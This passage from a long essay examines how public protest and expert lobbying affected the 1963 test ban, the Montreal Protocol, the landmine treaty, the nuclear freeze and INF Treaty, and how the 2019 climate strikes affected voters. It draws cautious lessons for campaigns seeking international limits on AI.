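The Senate came next. In the spring of 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*, Senator Frank Church thought the Senate would probably not approve a test ban that year. By early July, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found 73 percent of Americans in favor and 17 percent against. Forty-seven percent of Americans supported a ban unconditionally, and another 26 percent supported it with conditions, such as inspections. Only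 10 percent of the public gave reducing fallout as their reason. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the results, much as CeSIA now shows its poll to French advisers.

Although most Americans favored a test ban, few wrote to Washington to support it. Soon after the American University speech, the White House had counted 896 letters about it, almost all favorable, compared with 28,232 about a bill on freight rates. Opponents were more motivated to write. Cousins later recalled Kennedy saying in August that letters to Congress were running about fifteen to one against the treaty.

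Kennedy answered with a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins planned. It lobbied senators and ran a public campaign, and Cousins debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known critic, on television. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. *Test Ban Treaty*, an NZPA-Reuter news report from July 29, before the campaign started, shows that officials were already predicting at least 80 votes, and perhaps 83, when they needed 67. The committee may well have kept senators from withdrawing their support over the summer, but it probably didn't win many new votes.

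The Joint Chiefs supported the test ban treaty on several conditions, including a vigorous program of underground tests. A critic in The New York Review of Books later argued that the peace movement's greatest triumph had become a bonanza for the military, whose scientists learned to do almost everything underground. France and China refused to join the treaty, and France kept testing in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980.

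The main limit of the test ban as a model for AI is that it removed much of the fallout the public had objected to while weapons development continued where people couldn't see it. A similar AI agreement might ban the products that frighten voters but leave companies free to build more capable systems for internal use.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. American newspapers and television reported on the paper, and many shoppers stopped buying aerosols. In 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a ban. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols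 in 1978.

The public then largely lost interest, and experts led the next stage. In a 1992 article on the protocol, the political scientist Peter Haas credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and the officials who shared their views. Some of its members worked inside the United Nations Environment Programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department, where they could shape the negotiating position. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention with no binding cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

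Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had published firm proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The United States had wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1999. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed on a complete phaseout by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

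Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that experts can manage without the public, because no mass movement was demanding a treaty in 1986 and 1987. But shoppers in the 1970s had helped push American companies to give up the largest use of CFCs. The companies also faced the prospect of stricter American rules, partly because an environmental group had sued the government to get them. In September 1986 the main industry group came out in favor of international limits. American producers preferred a treaty to a domestic law because a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors.

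Europe provides a rough comparison. Consumers in Britain and France had mostly ignored the aerosol scare, and their governments resisted deep cuts in 1987. West Germany, where environmental politics was much stronger, pushed for larger cuts. Haas attributed such differences mainly to how much access the scientists had to each government. The effect of access is hard to separate from that of public concern, since officials listen to scientists more readily when voters share their worries.

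CFCs were also unusually easy to give up. They were a small part of the economy, a few companies made most of them, and the largest producer, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. The AI companies that would have to stop have no comparable substitute to sell, and they expect future systems to be worth far more than present ones. Some people also think that better AI could decide who leads the world, which nobody thought about CFCs.

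### A landmine treaty without the great powers

Six charities, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines, which keep killing farmers and children for decades after a war ends. Governments first negotiated in a United Nations forum that works by consensus, so reluctant states could block a ban. In 1996 these talks produced only weak restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside that forum and sign it by the end of 1997.

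The campaign to ban landmines combined publicity with a lot of private work. Its members briefed diplomats, commented on drafts and attended the negotiations. The Red Cross commissioned a study in which military experts concluded that mines had rarely made much difference in past wars. In 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, published an open letter telling President Bill Clinton that the armed forces could do without mines. In January 1997, Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola, and her photograph appeared around the world.

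At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for several exceptions, including one for the mines that defend South Korea. The campaigners urged the other governments to refuse, and they did. In December 122 governments signed a complete ban in Ottawa without the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

The treaty nevertheless changed behavior beyond its members. The United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the Gulf War. Members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and for years very few governments laid new ones.

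Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought mines back to Europe on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and in April Finland announced that it would leave too. All five countries border Russia. Estonia's parliament voted to leave by 81 to 1 and Finland's by 157 to 18, and all five had given formal notice by the end of August. A member can leave six months after giving notice unless it is at war, so Ukraine's 2025 decision to leave has doubtful legal force.

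The treaty required these countries to give up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbor kept, which was tolerable while an invasion seemed unlikely. Finland and Poland didn't join until 2012, and both left within a few years of the threat becoming real. Fear of Russia was enough to make them leave, without a campaign to turn their voters against the ban.

Some AI campaigners hope that middle powers could start an agreement without the United States or China. The landmine treaty suggests that such an agreement could create a stigma and change how some non-members behave. But with AI, the danger comes mainly from the countries that would stay out. Members could limit those countries only if they controlled something that AI developers need, such as the machines that make advanced chips. A member that came to fear a rival's AI would also have the same reason to leave that Finland had for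 leaving the landmine treaty.

### What the public could change

Knopf concludes more broadly from the Cold War that protest matters most at the beginning and the end. It can force a government to negotiate, as he thinks the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s did, and it can help a president win over the Senate. In between, negotiators work out the details with little regard for the movement.

The test ban fits this pattern well. The ABM Treaty fits less well, because Congress's reluctance to pay for missile sites affected how many the Americans could ask for. Landmine campaigners were able to influence the terms much more directly because the countries that cared most about the weapon couldn't block the deal, but those countries didn't sign it. A movement that insists on strict terms for AI might also have to choose between a strong text and the membership of the countries that matter.

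Protest can also help experts persuade officials in private. Knopf speculates that when a movement forces arms control onto the agenda, ministries have to prepare for talks, so officials write briefing papers and leaders learn about a danger they had avoided thinking about. If so, that would explain why officials suddenly listen to experts they had ignored for years.

The two kinds of campaigner needn't agree on the final goal. Adler notes that SANE had a very different vision of peace from the strategists who invented arms control and mostly expected nuclear weapons to stay. SANE sometimes helped them anyway, and scientists who wanted full disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Campaigners who want to pause AI and those who want incident reporting could cooperate on similar terms, though the disarmers never got full disarmament.

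Experts did not act entirely alone in any of the four cases. Montreal comes closest, but even there the public had acted earlier. This doesn't prove that the experts needed the public, because we can't compare these cases with the same experts pressing for the same treaty in a country where nobody had protested. The closest comparison is the ABM episode, in which scientists with direct access to the president lost the argument in 1967, and their side did much better once senators were hearing from angry constituents.

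### The campaigns that failed

People study these treaties because governments signed them, which makes the methods behind them look more reliable than they are. A commenter on Rani's essay made this point about Pugwash. Rani replied that the purpose was to learn how successful such meetings could be, which matters to a donor if a few big wins account for most of the good done. That is a fair defense for someone deciding whether to fund a series of conferences, but a campaigner learns little from it about the odds of success. Karnofsky found the case for Pugwash's influence fairly strong but doubted that a similar bargain would be available to donors today.

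Earlier campaigns probably had poor odds of success. Kennedy (1963) submitted the test ban for approval in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, describing it as the first concrete result of eighteen years of American efforts to limit the nuclear arms race. Scientists had lobbied in private and spoken in public for most of that time.

Support from both experts and the public has not been enough either. In 1996 Clinton signed a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. Polls showed large majorities in favor, and dozens of Nobel laureates supported it, but in October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, almost entirely along party lines. Few senators feared losing their seats over it. In 1963 the public had worried about fallout in their children's milk, but underground tests were out of sight, and the United States had already stopped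 its own in 1992.

An earlier campaign, which failed, is closer to the problem with AI. In March 1946 a group advising the State Department proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under the plan, the United States would hand over its weapons production, and other countries would agree not to build weapons. American atomic scientists campaigned for international control in the press and on lecture tours, so officials and the public heard the same warning from leading experts.

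But the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up building a weapon that only its rival had. Joseph Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build one. The Soviet government refused the plan and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

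## Did the nuclear freeze movement change superpower arms control?

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans supported a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop building nuclear weapons. The freeze movement resembles the call for a pause in AI more than any other Cold War campaign does, because it asked two rivals to halt a race while each suspected that the other would cheat. The two governments never signed a freeze, but in December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

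### A demand designed for a majority

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the demand, had been a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support the demand if it applied to both countries. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Reductions would come later. She said in TIME's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

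According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Randall Forsberg planned a four-year campaign that would win over peace groups, then churches and unions, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. Local activists did so sooner. In November 1980 they put a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where 59 of 62 towns voted for it. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

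Much of the movement's growth then came in reaction to Reagan, who began a huge military buildup while members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states with about a third of the country's voters, and it passed in all of them except Arizona. The closest win was in California, Reagan's home state, where it passed by 52 percent to 48.

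The movement had a harder time in Congress. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in June by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor. But on August 5 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a text by William Broomfield, a Republican (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the substitute as favoring a freeze after both sides had cut their forces sharply to equal levels, which was close to a proposal Reagan had already endorsed. Members could therefore vote with the president and still tell constituents they had voted for a freeze. Reagan had telephoned members himself, and in his diary,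 published by the Reagan Foundation, he credited the calls for the result.

Republicans lost 26 House seats in November 1982, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. By then the resolution asked for much less. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* shows that it left negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze and let the United States go on modernizing its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Under another amendment, reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, a freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that fall.

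### Wanting a deal with an enemy

Supporters of a freeze generally did not trust the Soviet Union. In late 1982, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* asked Americans how warmly they felt toward 24 countries, and the Soviet Union came last. Yet strong majorities in the same survey wanted an immediate freeze if the Soviets would agree to one. People can want a deal with a country they dislike, and the dislike may be one of their reasons.

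Their support depended on what they thought the deal would do. A New York Times/CBS poll, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), found 72 percent in favor of a freeze, but only 30 percent if it would give the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. The administration could therefore attack the freeze as favoring the Soviets, and on March 31, 1982, Reagan said that it would lock in a Soviet "margin of superiority." The Soviet Union did lead in land-based missiles, but the United States led at sea and in the air, and few voters could judge how the two leads compared.

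Many supporters were not angry with Reagan either. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported a poll in which 60 percent of evangelicals favored an immediate freeze, while 41 percent approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms and 26 percent disapproved. A politician who voted against the freeze had little to fear from voters who liked both the freeze and the president.

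### What the movement did to the timetable

The dates show which government decisions the movement could have influenced.

| Date | Movement | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | Forsberg proposes a two-sided freeze to peace groups | NATO plans new missiles in Western Europe and offers to negotiate |
| October–November 1981 | Huge marches in Western Europe | Reagan offers the "zero option"; talks on missiles in Europe begin |
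| March 1982 | Vermont towns vote; senators announce a freeze resolution | Reagan says he hopes for strategic arms talks that summer |
| June 1982 | New York rally | Strategic arms talks begin |
| November 1982 | Voters in eight more states back a freeze | Republicans lose House seats |
| March 1983 | House debates the freeze | Reagan gives his "evil empire" and missile defense speeches |
| October–November 1983 | Europeans march again; US Senate rejects the freeze | New missiles reach Europe; Soviet negotiators walk out |
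| January 1984 | Movement losing momentum | Reagan gives a conciliatory address |
| March 1985 | | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
| December 1987 | Freeze campaign has merged with SANE | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Knopf, who worked as an intern against the MX missile before he studied the freeze movement, argues that the movement mattered most at the start. The Reagan administration meant to put off new talks until it had modernized its arsenal. Knopf finds that, under pressure from the freeze, it began talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and hurried to develop its own proposals.

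This is plausible, but the movement deserves only part of the credit. Reagan had said in November 1981, when the freeze was still a mostly local campaign, that he wanted strategic talks to begin the next year. The Polish government imposed martial law that December, which made negotiating with Moscow awkward. When Reagan said on March 31 that he hoped to start that summer, The New York Times (1982) reported that the timing still depended on the international situation. The talks opened on June 29, seventeen days after the New York rally. The movement may have made it harder to use Poland as a reason for further delay, which would have brought the talks forward by a few months.

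Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War statistically, and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. This supports the claim that protest mattered in general, but the Cold War had only a few large waves of protest, so the test provides little evidence about any one of them.

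The best direct proof would be a document showing that an official changed a date or a proposal because of the freeze. Historians working in the Reagan Library have found a great deal about the movement, but most of it isn't this kind of evidence. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that it might crowd out almost every issue except jobs in public debate, and advised against deriding its supporters. A third argued that the White House had to adopt the "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of the movement. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, concludes from such papers that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to Reagan's reelection much more than as a question of foreign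 policy. Reagan's diary for the day of the New York rally doesn't mention it.

The memos are good evidence that the movement frightened officials, but weaker evidence that it changed what they were willing to sign. It clearly changed what Reagan said. On April 17, 1982, about a month after the senators announced their resolution, he tried to calm the protesters by telling them he was with them and declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He and Gorbachev put almost the same words into a joint statement in 1985, and the five original nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, after most of the period's treaties had ended.

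### Europe and the zero option

Protest in Western Europe had a more traceable effect on a treaty. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any European capital. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Kieninger points out that NATO would not accept either half of this plan without the other.

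The plan gave protesters a target and a deadline. About 300,000 people marched in Bonn in October 1981, and similar crowds gathered in other capitals. Their governments needed to show that Washington was serious about the talks. On November 18 Reagan announced the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. West German Social Democrats and peace activists had been discussing a "zero solution" for some time. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who did most to promote the American version, wanted it because he expected Moscow to refuse. He thought Europeans would then blame the Soviets and NATO could deploy its missiles.

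Knopf's *Beyond two-level games* (1993) uses this episode to amend Putnam's theory, which leaves out allies because it models only one domestic and one foreign bargaining table. European protesters pressed their own governments, which pressed Washington, and the protests also strengthened some officials' positions in Washington's internal debates. Knopf interviewed 23 American officials about how domestic forces affected arms control, and 17 of them brought up the European missiles or European pressure without being asked.

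Moscow refused, as Perle had expected. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. Conservatives won elections in West Germany and Britain in 1983. That October more than a million people protested across Western Europe. In November the West German parliament still voted to accept the missiles, and Soviet negotiators left the talks the next day.

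The European movement failed on its own terms. It may also have delayed a deal. Soviet leaders hoped that public opinion would stop the Western missiles, so they had little reason to give up hundreds of SS-20s for the same result. Any movement that is strong in only one of two rival countries runs this risk.

But the offer remained open, and Gorbachev accepted it in 1987. Some American conservatives, including Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, were dismayed, but Reagan could hardly disown a proposal he had been making for almost six years. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and each had let the other's inspectors onto its bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

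So the zero option, which officials had proposed largely for show in answer to a protest, became the text of the treaty. The protesters did not get the credit, and at first they did not want it. The historian E. P. Thompson, a leader of the British campaign, had responded to the proposal with "yes, but MORE." Still, campaigners for AI limits could learn that it is worth getting a leader to make even an insincere public offer, since a later leader on the other side may accept it.

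### The White House fights back

The administration worked hard to defeat the freeze. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, ran a group that drew on the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and he sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office that dealt with outside groups, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" before that state's vote in September 1982, but the freeze won there.

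Reagan also attacked the movement's loyalty. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest people, and in November he said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. His evidence included articles in *Reader's Digest*. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement, and an FBI report declassified in March 1983 supported this. Forsberg had designed the freeze to apply to both sides, partly to defend against this charge. The campaign had also put its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like a project of the East Coast left.

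The accusation still did some damage. A December 1982 poll for TIME found that 39 percent of Americans thought foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, while 32 percent saw a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June. But support for the freeze itself held steady. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 that averaged 72 percent in favor, almost the same as in 1982. Reagan had made people doubt the campaigners without changing their minds about the policy. That was probably enough for his purposes, because people are unlikely to take voting advice from a movement they distrust.

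The charge of Soviet control had a little more basis in Europe, where Moscow openly hoped to benefit from the protests and West European Communists took part in them. But that doesn't show that Moscow ran the protests, and *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann 2012) criticizes accounts that trace them back to the Kremlin.

The administration approached religious voters differently. Catholics had helped to elect Reagan, but the Catholic bishops were drafting a letter that condemned the arms race. A memo that circulated in the White House in December 1982 proposed dividing the bishops by turning the conversation to abortion. In a speech on March 8, 1983, to the National Association of Evangelicals, which had taken no position on the freeze, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires."

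Fifteen days later Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. It revived the idea of nationwide missile defense, which the ABM Treaty had ruled out in 1972. This reply was much more dangerous to the freeze movement than the talk of foreign agents, because Reagan now accepted that people were right to be afraid and offered them protection that did not depend on trusting Moscow.

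It is uncertain how far the freeze caused Reagan's missile defense program. Edward Teller, the physicist who had opposed the test ban, wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defense would be a "uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Reagan announced the program in the middle of the House debate on the freeze, surprising even George Shultz, the secretary of state. Peterson calls the program partly a response to the freeze. But Reagan had disliked relying on nuclear retaliation for years, and the MX missile's trouble in Congress also led his military chiefs to look for something new.

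If the movement did help produce the shield, it also helped create an obstacle to arms control. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Governments under pressure to pause AI could likewise promise voters a technical defense against other people's dangerous systems while continuing to build their own.

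### Who deserves credit for 1987

George H. W. Bush gave the simplest answer in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." On this view, the American military buildup forced Moscow to negotiate. Establishing that would require Soviet records showing that leaders made concessions because they feared American weapons. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two men who worked closely with Soviet leaders, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, all denied that the buildup had this effect, though they would have been reluctant to admit it.

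The argument that the American buildup led to arms control works better for the INF Treaty than for arms control in general. Moscow refused to scrap its missiles in 1981, when the United States had not yet deployed any to trade for them, and agreed in 1987, when it had deployed hundreds. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe and left the Soviet SS-20s in place. But the Soviets first responded to the new missiles by walking out of the talks, and they made a deal only under a new leader. The buildup may have given the United States something to trade, but it doesn't explain why Moscow decided to bargain.

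The Cold War historian Melvyn Leffler gives more weight to Reagan and Gorbachev themselves. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), he argues that Reagan's goodwill and wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev, while many of Reagan's own advisers distrusted the Soviet leader and disdained the president's hopes of abolishing nuclear weapons. In this account, the protesters could have changed arms control only by influencing the thinking of one of the two leaders.

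The best evidence that protest influenced Reagan is a remark that Shultz recorded in his memoirs. In the fall of 1983 Reagan told him that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go and see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner takes this as a sign that protest had rattled the president. But Reagan had belonged to a group that favored abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so protest could only have brought out an inclination he already had. Knopf thinks there is some evidence that it did.

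Reagan's address of January 16, 1984, is a harder case. He imagined an American couple, Jim and Sally, sheltering from the rain with a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, and finding they had a lot in common. Gorbachev can't explain this change of tone, because he took power fourteen months later. The political scientist Beth Fischer has stressed Reagan's alarm in late 1983, when he learned that Soviet leaders might really fear an American attack. That October he had also seen *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed," according to his diary. It was also an election year, and American missiles had just arrived in Europe, so he could talk about peace from what he considered a position of strength. All of these explanations fit the date, and the freeze movement, though already fading, fits it about as well. The movement had at least helped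 create the audience for the film, which nearly 100 million people watched.

As evidence that activists influenced Gorbachev, Wittner cites the Soviet leader's frequent meetings with Western activists and his statements that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups and scientists. Gorbachev was courting Western opinion when he made those statements, which makes them somewhat less reliable. The scientists who had direct access to Soviet leaders probably had more effect than the marches did.

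The political scientist David Meyer gives a less heroic account in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). He argues that the movement grew when Reagan shut the arms control establishment out of power and its members took their case to the public. Once Congress had taken up the freeze and the administration was talking again, these allies needed the movement less, and politicians kept its popular slogan while dropping most of its content. This explanation requires evidence that elite supporters left after winning modest concessions, and the House's votes for both the freeze and the MX provide some good early support. Wittner adds that media coverage fell quickly after 1983. Maar, who later expanded his research into the book *Freeze!*, lists Meyer among the writers who consider the movement effective. That is compatible with Meyer's account, since a government usually has to concede something to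 absorb a movement.

Maar thinks the movement's own successes undermined it. The strongest argument in its defense is that it made the buildup politically harder. Knopf's 1991 dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, lists changing the winning coalition in Congress as one of four ways activism affects policy, along with electoral pressure, ideas that officials find useful, and the public diplomacy of foreign governments. Congress did turn against the MX missile, capping the number at 50 in 1985 after Carter had planned 200 and Reagan 100.

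Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, argues that it makes no sense to credit the INF Treaty to either the peace movement or diplomacy alone. That is fair, but the European protests seem to have mattered more than the American freeze movement. Gorbachev would probably have signed a similar treaty without the freeze movement, but without the European protests he might have had no zero option to accept.

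### Why nobody signed a freeze

Under the American system, the movement had to persuade the president or replace him. The House resolution was not binding, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, which would have been 285 votes when the House passed the resolution on May 4, 1983. The resolution got 278 votes, even though its text had been heavily diluted, and the movement lacked the votes in the Senate.

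In 1984 the Democrats put a freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The movement had shown that most people agreed with it, but it had not made enough of them care. Unemployment had been the public's main worry in the 1982 Chicago survey. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, never made arms control a defining issue of the campaign. A Soviet fighter had also shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made any deal with Moscow look naive. Less than six weeks before the election, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House, which gave worried voters another reason to think that he would negotiate.

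Some activists had seen the weakness earlier. In California the campaign had spent about $2 million on advertisements, and the financier Harold Willens ran it from Los Angeles much like a business. One organizer complained that this had not built a network that could quickly produce a hundred letters, or twenty people to sit in at a congressman's office. Advertising can win a referendum, but it doesn't organize people to punish a member of Congress who votes for the freeze and then for the MX missile.

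Checking compliance was also a problem. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. This makes sense, since under a total ban any new missile is a violation and nobody has to count. But verifying a halt in production also required on-site inspectors, and as of 1982 the Soviet Union had never allowed anything like that. Soviet leaders praised the idea of a freeze knowing that Reagan would refuse it, so nobody found out whether they would have accepted the inspections.

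By the time a Soviet leader accepted inspectors, both sides had moved on to reductions. Reagan had said since March 1982 that a freeze did not go far enough. This sounded like an excuse at the time, and partly was one, because the Soviet stockpile grew by thousands of warheads over the next four years. Both countries stopped testing and largely stopped building new weapons in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended, through a series of separate decisions.

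## Has mass climate protest changed what governments agree?

The climate strikes of 2019 are easier to study than the freeze movement, which historians have to judge largely from memos, diaries and memoirs. Social scientists can compare thousands of places where the climate protests differed in size and see what followed in polls, elections and parliaments.

The strikes began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, skipped school to sit outside her country's parliament. Students elsewhere copied her, usually on Fridays, and called their movement Fridays for Future. More than a million people took part on March 15, 2019, and several million did that September. The strikers wanted governments to listen to climate scientists and cut emissions much faster, but had no particular treaty text in mind.

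Most strikers were too young to vote, and governments did not have to listen to them. They could affect an international agreement only indirectly, by changing what adults thought and how they voted, then what legislators said and national governments did, and finally what those governments offered other countries. The evidence gets weaker at each step because there are fewer cases to compare. Researchers have tens of thousands of survey interviews and about a thousand local election results, but Europe set only one new target for 2030, and the UN holds one climate conference a year.

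### What people thought

*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used 24,535 answers to a large German survey, given around the time of 17 prominent protests between 2016 and 2020. The survey runs throughout the year, so it is mostly chance whether someone answers just before a protest or just after it. The share of people worried about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest than in the two weeks before.

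That is a small change, but 81 percent of Germans were already worried in 2015, and most of the gain came from people who had not been worried at all. The effect shrank by about 1.4 points with each additional ten points of prior concern. AI campaigners may face the same limit in France if almost everyone there already favors red lines, as CeSIA's poll suggests.

Salience had more room to grow. The share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing problems rose from about 10 percent to almost 60 percent in 2019, according to Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*. The strikes probably caused part of the increase, but Germany had also just had a severe drought, and in October 2018 UN scientists had published an alarming report on 1.5 degrees of warming.

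Experiments can rule out such coincidences but are less realistic. In *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020), Bugden showed 1,421 Americans descriptions of protests. Peaceful marches increased support among Democrats and independents but neither raised nor lowered it among Republicans. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues told politically interested Germans during an election campaign how many people had marched. This made them think the movement was more effective, but it did not change their views on the environment or how they meant to vote.

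### Votes and the weather

Checking whether the Greens gained more votes where more people marched can overstate the effect of protest, because people march most in places where green support was already rising. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) illustrates the problem with the Last Generation, a German group known for blocking roads. Support for the Greens rose one or two days *before* the group's protests and then faded. Environmental news had probably prompted both the rise in support and the protests. A researcher who looked only at monthly figures might have credited the protests with the rise.

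Researchers often use rain to get around this. Rain keeps some people at home, and whether it rains on a particular Friday has nothing to do with local politics. Suppose two similar counties normally get the same amount of rain in March. On strike day, one stays dry and 1,000 people march, while the other is wet and 600 march. If the Greens later gain 6 points in the dry county and 5.6 in the wet one, the extra 400 marchers appear to have added 0.4 points.

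The method assumes that rain affected the vote only by shrinking the march. It also requires a strike that organizers could not hold again a week later, so researchers use the one on March 15, 2019, which the movement had announced worldwide. A harder problem is that neighboring counties have similar weather and often similar politics, so 400 German counties provide far fewer than 400 separate tests.

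Fabel and colleagues collected records of 3,906 German climate protests in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county traveled to them. The Greens' vote share rose by 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a county and the average). That is about a twentieth of the party's 15.4 percent average in the previous elections. When the researchers used rainfall to estimate the effect and adjusted for similarities between neighboring counties, the figure fell to 0.43 points, barely distinguishable from zero. The standard version of the rainfall method gave 2.3 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

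Their evidence about distance is more persuasive. The phone data link marchers to their home counties even if they marched elsewhere, and the link with Green voting held whether people traveled to a protest or marched at home. In a separate survey, parents were more likely to switch to the Greens where participation was high, but people without children at home were not. This fits the idea that teenagers were persuading their parents. It is hard to explain by a general local turn toward the Greens, which should also have affected people without children at home.

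Other estimates are larger. In *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, the political scientist António Valentim argues that protests influence voters through repetition. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds protest groups, reports his figures for the 2021 German election in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). Local strikes raised the Greens' vote share by about 2.2 percentage points, and each additional strike added roughly half a point. The effect of each additional strike must eventually shrink, since at half a point each, forty strikes in one town would add twenty points.

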